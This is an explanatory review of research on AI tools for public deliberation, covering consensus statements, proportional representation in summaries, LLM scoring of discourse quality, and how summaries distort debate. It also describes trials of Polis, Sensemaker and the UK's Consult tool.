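The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, is designed to write a statement that a divided group can endorse, and it gives people with minority views a chance to object. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, who mostly worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

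Each member first writes an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, giving every member equal weight. The members rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the members vote again.

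Tessler and colleagues measured how much the majority and minority influenced the group statements. They used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would give the statement's position. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the criticisms. This did not make the statements less popular overall, as participants in the three main experiments preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time.

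A statement's position on a line does not show which reasons it contains, so a statement could move towards the minority by toning down the majority's claims while leaving out every reason the minority gave. In a separate comparison without criticisms, outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine's statements and those of human mediators in whether they included the minority view.

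The participants' own opinions also changed. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29–32% of the time and the minority 20–26%. A minority can therefore gain weight in the text while losing supporters in the group. That is a concern if those supporters gave way because they felt outnumbered, but not if good arguments persuaded them. Tessler and colleagues found that groups shown more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority. Simple repetition therefore probably did not cause the shift, but the finding does not show what did.

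The method would be harder to use on a long thread. A single dissenter makes up 20% of a group of five but 0.1% of a thread of 1,000. In the small group, the dissenter's criticism goes straight into the next prompt, whereas most commenters on a long thread will not come back to criticise a draft. A statement that a thousand people can endorse may also be too vague to be useful. Tessler and colleagues expect the method to work with newer models for groups of hundreds, but they tested it only on small groups.

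### Reserving a place for each group

A single statement has to be a compromise. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that produces several statements, which can contradict one another, and guarantees large enough groups a place among them.

With n people and k statements, a group needs at least n/k members to claim a place on the list. The method matches each person to one statement, and each statement to n/k people, rounded up or down. The list has what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation unless some group of n/k or more people would all rate another possible statement at or above a certain level, but all rate their own matched statements below that level.

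The program builds the list one statement at a time:

1. It looks for the statement with the highest possible rating from the (n/k)th most satisfied person, so at least n/k people like it that much.
2. It matches this statement to the n/k people who would rate it highest.
3. It sets those people aside and repeats the process with the rest.

Setting people aside protects minorities because the members of a large group have no influence on the remaining statements once the group has its share.

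Of the 14 people who oppose closing the street, ten raised lost trade and four raised disabled access. Suppose they would rate three possible statements as follows, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Statement | Each of the ten | Each of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Shops would lose trade | 6 | 1 |
| Disabled drivers would lose access | 1 | 6 |
| Fewer people could get into town | 4 | 4 |

If the council wants two statements, each has to represent seven people. The seventh-highest rating is 6 for lost trade, 1 for disabled access and 4 for the broad statement, so the program chooses lost trade and sets aside seven of the ten people who raised it. That leaves the other three and the four who raised disabled access. The lowest rating among these seven is 1 for either specific statement and 4 for the broad one, so the program adds the broad one, "Fewer people could get into town". The list meets the standard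 but doesn't mention disabled drivers.

With three statements, the groups have five, five and four people. The first two statements are about lost trade, perhaps one about passing customers and one about deliveries. The remaining four people get "Disabled drivers would lose access", but the guarantee didn't require this, because it covers only groups of at least 14/3 people, which means five. With four statements, the minimum falls to 3.5, so the guarantee covers the group of four. Even then, it ensures only that at least one of them is matched to a statement they would rate 6.

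Fish and colleagues proved that the process always meets the standard if the statements are the best possible and the predicted ratings are exact. In practice, GPT-4o produced the statements and predicted the ratings. Its predictions of how people would rate statements about abortion policy were wrong by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

Fish and colleagues used the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion to write five statements, then asked another 100 people to rate them. After seeing the ratings, they matched each person to a statement in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A list from a single plain request to GPT-4o did nearly as well, with 78. Matching people this way makes both figures somewhat flattering.

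They also looked for groups with a shared complaint. The largest had five members for their own list and nine for the plain list. The five would have given the top rating to a missing statement in favour of criminalising abortion in all cases. A group needed 20 members to be entitled to a place on the list, so a list of five statements can omit a view that 5% of people hold strongly and still meet the standard.

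The theory also shows a risk in summarising by batches. For 1,000 people and five statements, no method can guarantee balanced justified representation for every possible set of opinions if each prompt for new statements covers at most 160 people. A statement with wide support overall may not stand out in any batch. Fish and colleagues think real opinions are unlikely to form such difficult cases, and prove that random samples are enough when opinions have a simpler structure.

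A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people. In a 100-word summary of the street thread, the four people who raised disabled access would control 13 words, enough for "Disabled drivers would lose access because they cannot walk from the car park". The person worried about the church would control three. Boehmer and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Their program beat four simpler methods on drug reviews and comments from a Polis discussion.

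### Checking a list for overlooked groups

The same idea can be used to check a list that a person or another program wrote. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Question the Questions* for deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in small groups and put questions to experts. The groups propose far more questions than there is time for, so a moderator usually chooses among them.

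De and colleagues used a simpler standard, justified representation, which doesn't match people to questions. A group counts as overlooked if some omitted question interests every member more than any question on the list interests any of them. The score is the size of the largest overlooked group divided by n/k, so lower is better and a score below 1 meets the standard. In one session, 57 people had eight questions, so n/k was about seven. The largest overlooked group had six people under the moderator's choice, for a score of 0.84, and three under the best choice from the participants' own questions, for a score of 0.42.

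The audit covered 12 sessions on US political reform and on AI.

| How the questions were chosen | Average score | Range | Sessions with a score below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from participants' questions (average of 100 lists) | 1.25 | 1.08–1.46 | 0 of 12 |
| By the moderator | 1.10 | 0.74–2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100 lists) | 0.82 | 0.55–1.05 | 9 of 12 |
| Best of GPT-4o's 100 lists | 0.44 | 0.28–0.58 | 12 of 12 |
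| Best selection of participants' questions | 0.37 | 0.24–0.53 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-4o's lists did better on average than the moderator's in 10 of the 12 sessions. Its best list beat the best selection of participants' questions in three sessions, matched it in three and did worse in six, including all four with more than 100 people. Model-written questions read more smoothly, but the results give no general reason to prefer them. De and colleagues point out that using people's own questions may also help with trust and transparency.

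The comparison is unfair to the moderators because a program chose the best lists using the same scores that appear in the table. The moderators did not know about the scores and may have had other aims, such as avoiding questions the experts could not answer. De and colleagues also had no record of which questions interested each participant, and nobody asked the participants. The researchers assumed that people cared about a question to the extent that its embedding resembled that of their own question. The selections still met the standard when the researchers scored them with different embedding models.

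A list can pass this audit and still omit a minority view. Suppose the three key points listed for the street thread are cleaner air, lost trade and children's safety, and the largest overlooked group is the four people who raised disabled access. With 30 people and three key points, n/k is ten, so the list scores 0.4 and passes easily. The size of the overlooked group and the question it wanted to ask are more useful than the score, because a council that saw "four people, disabled access" could decide to add a line about it.

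### Who decides how much space a view deserves?

Giving views space in proportion to their support could itself be seen as a political choice, but Boehmer and colleagues point out that giving them equal space can be highly misleading. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with an equally long statement for each side includes everyone but makes the group look evenly divided. Under their rule, the majority gets nine tenths of the words.

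Giving each view space in proportion to its number of supporters shows fairly how opinion divides among commenters, but it may be a poor guide to a decision. If nine out of ten people make the same argument, the extra words given to them will mostly repeat it. If the tenth is the only disabled resident who commented, the council may learn more from that comment than from the other nine. Counting supporters also treats a slight preference and serious personal hardship as equal, and it favours people who comment over those who don't. Even a perfectly proportional summary of 30 people's comments would reveal little about what the whole town thinks, and an organised campaign can gain more space by recruiting commenters.

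One reply is that every summary divides up its space somehow. A language model that is simply asked for a summary does this by an unwritten rule, so nobody can challenge it. Fish and colleagues argue that voting rules with AI components should be justified by explicit principles, as other voting rules are. Once a rule is explicit, people can ask for a different one. For example, the same software could look for the statement that the least satisfied person rates highest.

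Another reply is that a list of arguments can show support with numbers rather than space. "Ten people argued that shops would lose trade, and four that disabled drivers would lose access" gives the two arguments similar space without suggesting that they are equally common. This is usually the best solution for a council, because it shows the full range of reasons and how many people gave each. It works less well for a thread with 200 distinct arguments, because few people will read to the end of the list, so its order favours the views near the top.

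Fish and colleagues also propose a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the model's, and the organisers would reject the list if the votes revealed an overlooked group large enough to claim a place on it. This leaves the final decision to people, but someone still has to choose the length of the list, which determines how large a group must be. In the example of the 14 opponents, the four who raised disabled access had a right to a place if the council asked for four statements, but not if it asked for three.

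## What goes wrong when a summary is used to judge the quality of a discussion?

A list of key points shows what people argued, but a council may also want to know how well they argued. Discourse quality is how far a discussion meets standards such as giving reasons, showing respect and answering objections. It matters to anyone deciding how much weight to give a consultation, and to researchers comparing websites or parliaments.

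A language model can help to judge the quality of a discussion in three ways. It can score the full text of every comment. A person or a model can rate the discussion from the summary alone. Someone can also use figures from the grouping, such as the number of distinct arguments or the degree of agreement, as quality scores. The summary and its figures leave out most of the evidence about how people argued, but they are tempting to use because they already exist.

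### The Discourse Quality Index

The standard measure is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues introduced in 2003 for debates in parliaments. Trained coders read one speech at a time and score it in several categories. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven: participation, the level of justification, the content of the justification, respect for the groups a policy would help, respect for other people's demands, respect for counterarguments, and constructive politics (looking for solutions or compromises).

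*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis by Liu (2026), uses three of these categories because a coder can judge them from a single speech and theorists treat them as central to good deliberation. The table shows the thesis's scales, with invented examples from the street thread.

| Category | Score | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0 | No reason | "Just close it." |
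| | 1 | One weak reason | "Close it, because cars are wrong here." |
| | 2 | A recognisable argument | "Close it, because exhaust fumes set off my daughter's asthma." |
| | 3 | Several linked reasons | "Half our customers drive in from the villages and won't walk from the edge of town, so we would lose trade." |
| Respect for groups | 0 | An insult to a group | "Drivers are selfish idiots." |
| | 1 | A neutral mention | "Drivers would have to park elsewhere." |
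| | 2 | Support for a group's standing | "Disabled residents have as much right to the town centre as anyone." |
| Counterarguments | 0 | No mention of the other side | "The air would be cleaner." |
| | 1 | A mention without an answer | "People moan about the shops, but they always do." |
| | 2 | An answer to the other side's reasons | "The shops would keep their customers, because there is a car park behind the church." |

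These scales favour one style of arguing. A comment like "My father can't walk from the car park" leaves readers to draw the conclusion, so a strict coder might give it 0 for justification. Liu acknowledges that some theorists defend personal testimony and emotion as legitimate parts of a debate. The full index also ranks appeals to the common good above other reasons, so a trader would lose points for admitting that they fear for their own shop. Theorists dispute this ranking too.

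The index has no standard rule for combining scores into one figure for a whole debate. Suppose the nine people who posted twice about cleaner air each gave a proper reason the first time, scoring 2, and wrote only "Fumes!" the second time, scoring 0. Their average score for justification is 1 if every comment counts, but 2 if only each person's best comment counts.

### How well do models score full comments?

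Liu tested four models on 200 extracts, each of 20 to 200 words, from House of Commons debates on public safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored every extract five times in each category, and the final score was the median of the four models' median scores. Two people, one of them Liu, scored the same extracts independently. The table shows their agreement on two statistics that correct for chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

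| Category | Statistic | Liu and the second coder | Models and Liu | Models and the second coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | AC1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| | Weighted kappa | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Respect for groups | AC1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| | Weighted kappa | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Counterarguments | AC1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | Weighted kappa | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

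The two statistics differ so much because most extracts got the same score. For respect, each coder gave the middle score, 1, to between 76% and 94% of them, so a program could agree with people most of the time by giving every extract a 1. This kind of agreement counts for a lot in AC1 and very little in weighted kappa. Liu planned to use kappa as the main statistic but switched to AC1 in the thesis because the scores were so lopsided, which is a recognised remedy. The low kappas still matter because they show that the coders seldom agreed on which extracts stood out, and comparing good debates with bad ones depends on that agreement.

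Liu considered the models an adequate substitute for a human coder if their AC1 with Liu was within 0.10 of the AC1 between the two human coders. The models passed in all three categories. For counterarguments, this mostly shows that the people disagreed as much as the models did. Liu gave the top score to 47.5% of the extracts, and the second coder gave it to 1%. Liu credited any real engagement with an opposing view, while the second coder wanted an explicit rebuttal that named it. In the street thread, "There's a car park behind the church" might get 2 from Liu and 0 from the second coder. The thesis concludes that models could score justification and respect on their own, with a person checking counterarguments. But the kappa between the two human coders was 0.12, so relying on models alone for justification seems premature too.

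Shizgal and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. They had six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, score 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament in segments of up to 1,500 words. When the models used the original index, their agreement on the level of justification was only 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. Agreement was much higher on manners, at 0.79 for respect and civility in a scoring guide that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from academic papers, and 0.83 for orderly procedure in one it wrote from meeting transcripts.

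The guides written from transcripts produced more agreement on average (0.57 to 0.58) than the original index (0.40), but this may be partly because they measured easier things. Only the guides that drew on theory had categories for justification and for replying to others, while the transcripts led to categories such as how efficiently the chair ran the meeting. The more consistent guides were not clearly more accurate, since every guide's scores correlated at about 0.6 with a separate model's judgements of short exchanges.

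A model that disagrees with people is not always wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu and Tian (2026) had five language-model systems and three trained people label 2,560 messages from teachers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' labels overlapped with people's by 0.30 on average, while people's labels overlapped with each other's by 0.52. But an expert who compared sets of labels without knowing their source preferred the human ones 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, a difference well within chance. The study used only one expert, and the labels described teachers' messages rather than the quality of a debate. Even so, a similar blind comparison would be a good addition to tests of discourse quality, especially where human coders disagree as much as they did here.

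### High scores without a real exchange

Even accurate scores for each comment can miss whether people with different views engaged with one another. *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces DelibSim, a program in which five language-model agents discuss a question that a citizens' assembly has considered. Of the 1,980 sessions, 660 were surveys without a discussion, included to measure how much answers change without one. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analyses the results, which cover 12 topics and models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

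DelibSim measures discourse quality with AQuA, an automated measure related to the Discourse Quality Index. According to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), AQuA scores each criterion, such as rationality, respect or storytelling, with a separately trained component, then combines the scores.

DelibSim also uses the Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI, which tests whether people's reasons and conclusions fit together across a group. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates a set of statements about the issue and ranks the policy options. For every pair of participants, one correlation shows how similar their ratings are and another how similar their rankings are. Then:

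DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs)

A group can score well without reaching agreement. Suppose a shopkeeper and a parent have opposite views on what matters and on closing the street. If their correlations are −0.6 for ratings and −0.5 for rankings, the gap is only 0.1, and they score well because their disagreement is consistent. If they had ranked the options almost identically for opposite reasons, with correlations of −0.6 for ratings and 0.9 for rankings, the gap would be 1.5.

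| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, from 0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| Change in DRI | +0.099 | +0.029 |

Diversity here is the average distance between two participants' survey answers. The models' discussions scored about as well as people's on AQuA, but the models started with about a third as much diversity. People's views moved closer together during discussion, while the models' moved slightly apart. The DRI figure for the models comes from sessions with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. In the transcripts, the models politely built on each other's points and rarely defended incompatible positions, which the quality scores alone would not show.

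The comparison has weaknesses. The human quality score comes from a separate event, the Europolis deliberative poll, while the other human figures come from the 12 assemblies. The low diversity also results partly from giving all the agents the same instructions. In a follow-up of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each agent values drawn from real participants' answers, and diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. DRI did not improve, though, so different starting views were not enough to make the agents reason more like the assemblies.

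Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested more directly whether good scores require an exchange. Groups of six GPT-6-sol agents debated Korean policy questions for three rounds. In a second version, each agent saw only its own earlier turns. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored both versions, and the isolated monologues did at least as well as the debates on justification, concern for the common good and respect. Respect averaged 1.95 out of 2 in debates where no agent changed sides and 1.25 in debates where some did. A debate can be good without changing anyone's mind, but a reader could not tell from these scores whether the agents had listened to each other.

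Both studies examined discussions between language models, but the same scores could also hide a lack of diversity in a thread written by people. If the 14 opponents of the closure had never found the website, the remaining comments might be polite and well argued, and the thread would score higher than it does now.

### How a summary changes the evidence

A rater who works from a summary has all these problems and some new ones, such as missing rudeness that the summary leaves out. Suppose one supporter of the closure writes "Selfish idiots, you'd let children choke so you can park by the chemist." The comment deserves 0 for respect, but if it is summarised as supporters being concerned about children's health, the rater can't tell that anyone was rude. The summary has then removed evidence of manners, which is what models agree on best when scoring.

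Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) measured this smoothing in news. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, they collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from three web browsers. On average, the browsers toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, and added anger to 2.3% of those that did not. The first figure varied widely by browser, with 73% for Microsoft Edge and 42% for Perplexity Comet.

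Summaries can make a text sound milder or more negative. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and three small open models on product reviews and media interviews. About 22% of the summaries had a different overall sentiment from the source. Of the interview summaries, 9–13% turned a negative text neutral and 7–9% turned a neutral one negative. Softening hostile threads probably raises their ratings, but this is an inference.

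Summaries can also make weak arguments look stronger. One objection to the closure might read "Shops will die, obviously", which scores 0 for justification. Another might give figures for how many customers arrive by car, which could score 3. Both become "Shops would lose trade", and a model that tends to write full explanations may add "because fewer customers would pass". A rater would probably give that sentence a 2, which is too high for the first comment and too low for the second. A careless thread and a careful one can therefore end up with the same summary. This is an inference from what a key point is, not a measured result.

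Leaving replies and concessions out of a summary affects the score for counterarguments. If a summary of the street thread omits the remark about the car park and the concession, a rater will see two sides that ignored each other. *How did we get here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from ChangeMyView. One person rudely dismissed another's answer, the other replied with sarcasm and then apologised, and they carried on calmly. GPT-3.5's ordinary summary covered their opinions on capitalism but left out the rudeness and the apology. When instructed to describe how the conversation developed, GPT-3.5 mentioned that it became heated but still left out the apology.

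Hua and colleagues then compared 20 of these specially instructed summaries with human-written ones of the same conversations. All the human summaries mentioned tone at least once, compared with 75% of the machine ones. A change of tone was mentioned in 75% of the human summaries and 50% of the machine ones. The comparison measured these losses on only a few conversations and with an old model, and their effect on ratings is inferred.

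Repetition can make an argument look stronger, so "cleaner air (18 comments)" seems better supported than "lost trade (10 comments)". But nine people repeating themselves add no reason, answer or courtesy, and so nothing that the index rewards. A rater who saw only the list might still take the larger number as a sign of a more thorough discussion, though this too is only an inference.

A summary can make disagreement look like consensus. Cunningham and colleagues report detailed results for seven provisions from one of the European Parliament debates they studied. On their scale, where 0.5 means an even balance, the provisions scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the debate itself and between 0.82 and 1.00 in Claude Haiku's summary. Their method exaggerates such gaps, but the summary did state that "the consensus seemed to be" that Europe must invest in education, research and innovation. The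 method counted this sentence as support for a provision about better regulation.

*Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026) reports a related error when Llama 3.1 8B looked for points of consensus in five House of Commons debates. The model often listed points without showing that more than one speaker had endorsed them. In the first round of tests, only 17% of its consensus points matched points two annotators had agreed on, though the model is small and the prompts were still in development. The equivalent in the street thread would be writing "Commenters agreed that the air would be cleaner" when nine people said so and most of the others never mentioned it.

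A summary can also make the opposite error, false balance. The sentence "Some commenters expected shops to lose trade, while others no longer did" gives nine people and one person equal weight. It makes the debate look more evenly divided and more open-minded than it was, so the harm to a quality rating depends on what the rater values. The claim that a summary would mislead a rater in this way is an inference.

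Finally, a fluent summary may raise the rating of a poor debate because it is pleasant to read. If the street thread consisted of insults and half-sentences, a summary with three well-organised sentences about air, trade and access would still make it sound thoughtful. The nearest evidence, on research abstracts, is mixed. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred abstracts that a language model had edited, compared with 27–28% for those written entirely by people or by a model. But the preference came from participants who knew how each abstract was written. There was no significant difference among those who did not know, so this knowledge seems to have influenced participants more than the quality of the writing did.

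A summary's slant can also shift readers' opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed issues. People shown an AI summary with their results ended up with attitudes closer to its stance than people shown no summary. The experiment measured opinions on the issues, not on the quality of a debate, so the effect of a summary's fluency on quality ratings is still an inference.

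### Why counts make poor quality scores

The number of distinct arguments in a summary depends on how broadly its headings group them. Even a reliable count would measure variety more than quality, so a thread with 12 unsupported assertions would score higher than one in which people examined four arguments carefully.

Jang and colleagues explain an established measure called argument repertoire, which is the number of distinct reasons a person gives for each side. Someone who writes "Good for our lungs, terrible for the shops" has given one reason for each side, which suggests some understanding of the opposing view. A program could calculate this measure from a record of who made which argument, but not from the usual list of key points. That list would show the same counts, such as 15 people giving reasons for the closure and 14 against, whether or not any of them understood the other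 side.

The level of agreement is just as ambiguous. The street thread is split almost evenly, which could reflect a stubborn quarrel or a fair discussion of a hard choice. Strong agreement could mean that people persuaded one another, that opponents gave up, or that everyone thought alike from the start, as DelibSim's agents largely did. The DRI can distinguish some of these cases, but it requires survey answers from before and after the discussion, which a comment thread doesn't include.

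### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have had people rate the quality of the same debates from the full text and from a summary. The closest is another part of the study by Hua and colleagues, who cut off ChangeMyView conversations before the end and asked 20 students to predict which ones would turn abusive. Half of the conversations did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some students read the transcripts and others read summaries written specifically to describe tone and interaction.

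| What the students read | Correct predictions | Confidence, from 1 to 5 | Time per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 60% | 3.5 | 132 seconds |
| Machine-written summary | 59% | 3.6 | 45 seconds |
| Human-written summary | 62% | 4.0 | 31 seconds |

The summaries saved a lot of time without an obvious loss of accuracy, although everyone's accuracy was so close to chance that a moderate loss would have been hard to detect. Readers of the human-written summaries were significantly more confident than readers of the transcripts, but almost equally accurate. A program that made the same predictions did better from summaries describing tone and interaction (67.3%) than from ordinary summaries (58.3%) or full transcripts (60.0%). Summaries that describe tone and interaction might therefore help a rater, but councils and newspapers usually publish ordinary ones.

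A proper test of whether people can judge a discussion from its summary would use threads that range from very good to very bad. Some would be pairs that make the same arguments in different manners, such as one where people answer objections and one where they trade insults. Trained coders would score every comment in full to provide a reference. Other raters would be randomly assigned to judge each thread from the full text, an ordinary summary, a list of key points with counts, or a summary that describes tone and replies. These raters would all answer the same questions about reasons, respect and counterarguments, and say how confident they were. They would need a "cannot tell" option, because a list of key points may not show whether people were respectful.

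To isolate the effect of fluency, some raters would get a clumsily worded summary with the same content. Language models could repeat the whole task to show whether they make the same mistakes as people. The number of threads matters more than the number of raters, because a few unusual threads could otherwise determine the result. If the average change in rating were half as large as its typical variation between threads, about 34 threads would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

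The analysis should compare how the threads rank by rating as well as their average ratings. A researcher could still use summaries to compare websites if they raised every rating by half a point, but no correction could recover the difference between good and bad threads if summaries brought them to nearly the same rating, as the examples above suggest they might.

Liu proposes an easier check that someone could run today: using automated scores to flag summaries that make the contributions look better or worse than they were. This would need some adaptation, because the index is designed to score what one speaker says and a summary has no speaker. A model could read the summary and predict the original comments' average scores for respect, justification and counterarguments. A large gap between the predicted and actual averages for any of the three would show that the summary misrepresents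 it.

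## What has happened when governments and platforms used these summaries?

Polis, the platform where participants vote on each other's short statements, groups people by their votes without analysing the text of the statements. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, explain that its developers avoided text analysis because software in 2012 could not do it reliably for short statements. Organisers have since used Polis for thousands of conversations, and Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted it nationally.

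### Grouping people by their votes

On Polis, participants answer an open question with short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most. This gives each person a position on a flat map, with people who vote alike close together.

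K-means clustering divides the people on the map into groups. It places a few centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. An automated report lists the statements that best distinguish each group and those that every group supports.

Looking at each group separately matters because overall support can hide a division between groups. Suppose the 15 supporters and 14 opponents of the street closure vote on two proposals. All 15 supporters and five opponents agree with closing the street on Saturdays, while ten supporters and ten opponents agree with keeping parking bays for disabled drivers. Each proposal gets 20 of the 29 votes, but only keeping the parking bays has a majority in both groups.

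Votes can separate opposing arguments that embeddings place together, since few people would agree with both. Voting also includes people who write nothing, about 90% of participants in most large Polis conversations.

But votes do not record reasons, so a parent worried about asthma and someone who dislikes drivers could be put in the same group. In a large conversation, the table is also mostly empty, because there may be thousands of statements and most people vote on fewer than 100. An issue that attracts many similar statements also has extra influence on the map.

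### Claude's summaries of Bowling Green

To reduce the expert work each Polis report requires, Small and colleagues tried using Claude to summarise the results of a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. In it, about 2,000 of 65,000 residents discussed what would make the area a better place to live.

The first version of Claude they tried could process only about 8,000 tokens, so they gave it the statements in batches and merged the results. The topics Claude listed matched what they expected from their own analysis, but its summaries were vague. One read "Group 0 mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", so a reader can't tell whether the group wanted more or less done about the crisis.

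A later version could process 100,000 tokens, enough for the whole conversation and each group's votes. Its summaries stated positions more clearly. In one, Group 0 was more in favour of treating addiction as a health issue, and Group 1 was more in favour of harsher sentences for drug users. But another summary listed investment in education as a point both groups supported and more funding for schools as a point that divided them. Each could be accurate for different statements, but the summary did not link to the statements, so readers couldn't check.

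Small and colleagues said the early summaries agreed with manual analysis, but gave no accuracy figure. The researchers were from the non-profit that maintains Polis and from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and nobody independent rated the summaries. The pilot shows that the method was workable in 2023, but provides little evidence of how often it goes wrong.

They acknowledged the risks, including invented details, missing perspectives and political bias. To look for bias, they had Claude vote on every statement, and its votes were closer to those of Group 0, the more socially progressive group. This is a reason to check whether the summaries favoured Group 0, though it doesn't prove that they did.

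They also stopped advising moderators to remove duplicate statements and recommended removing only abusive ones, because there is no clear line between a duplicate and a different way of putting a point. Some moderators had also deleted reasonable statements that challenged how the organisers had framed the question.

### Sensemaker

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Sensemaker, a toolkit that combines text and votes. A language model first lists the topics in a conversation, with subtopics if the user wants them. It then assigns the statements to topics in batches, and a statement can belong to several topics. Finally, it writes a report with an overview and a section on each subtopic.

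Each of these sections has two parts. The first lists themes drawn from the text of all the statements in the subtopic. The second lists points of agreement and disagreement, drawn from the statements with the clearest votes either way, and links each point to the statements behind it. Sensemaker excludes statements with fewer than 20 votes from the second part, so that two votes in favour don't look like broad support. This is sensible, but it works against people who post late. An objection about ambulance access raised on the last day of voting could appear as a theme, but if it got fewer than 20 votes it couldn't appear as a point of agreement, even if everyone who voted on it agreed.

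These reports are easy to misread. "Arts and Culture (17%)" means that 17% of the statements were about that topic, however many people wrote them. The label "high agreement" is relative to the other subtopics in the same conversation, so a subtopic could get that label even in a bitter dispute. The overview also leaves out the points of agreement and disagreement, so an official who reads only the overview will miss them.

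According to Jigsaw's documentation, about 90% of comments go into the same topics when the program runs again. This is much more consistent than the lists of themes in the tests by Bagal and colleagues, but about 100 statements in a conversation of 1,000 would still change topics. The developers checked the summaries for invented content by hand and with language models, but the documentation gives no error rate. It lists a cost of less than a dollar for analysing about 1,000 statements with Gemini 1.5 Pro in April 2025.

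### Consult and the Scottish trial

The UK government has published more detailed tests of Consult, a tool built by its Incubator for AI development team to analyse written answers to public consultations. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Consult lists themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

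*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports Consult's first live trial, on a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded. Four officials reviewed the themes. Six then went through the responses, saw the themes Consult had assigned to each, and corrected any mistakes.

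The main measure was an F1 score, calculated for each response and then averaged:

F1 = 2 × themes in common ÷ (themes ticked by the tool + themes ticked by the reviewer)

If Consult ticks only cleaner air and the reviewer ticks both cleaner air and children's safety, the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.67. The average score was 0.76, and reviewers left the ticks unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier trial, two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time.

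Makinson and colleagues conclude that the corrections had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. The BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* quoted officials as calling the results "nearly identical" to those of humans. The one question with printed counts suggests more caution. Consult put theme A first, with 318 responses to theme B's 277, but after the corrections B was first with 329 and A had 250. Without the corrections, an official would have been wrong about the most common view on that question. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

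Consult also rarely labelled responses as falling outside the list of themes. It used "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to mark negative comments, but others marked arguments missing from the list. The reviewers later found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, before it was shortened for use, and said they should have trusted that version more.

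Human editing therefore seems to have had mixed effects, since it also improved the list in places. For example, a theme about "all protected characteristics" was split into one for each characteristic because officials knew they would need to consider these separately.

### Why agreement scores can flatter a tool

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) was much larger. It had 125 people review 87,738 responses to a consultation on health and disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 for agreement with a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 between pairs of reviewers. The report concludes that Consult agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with one another.

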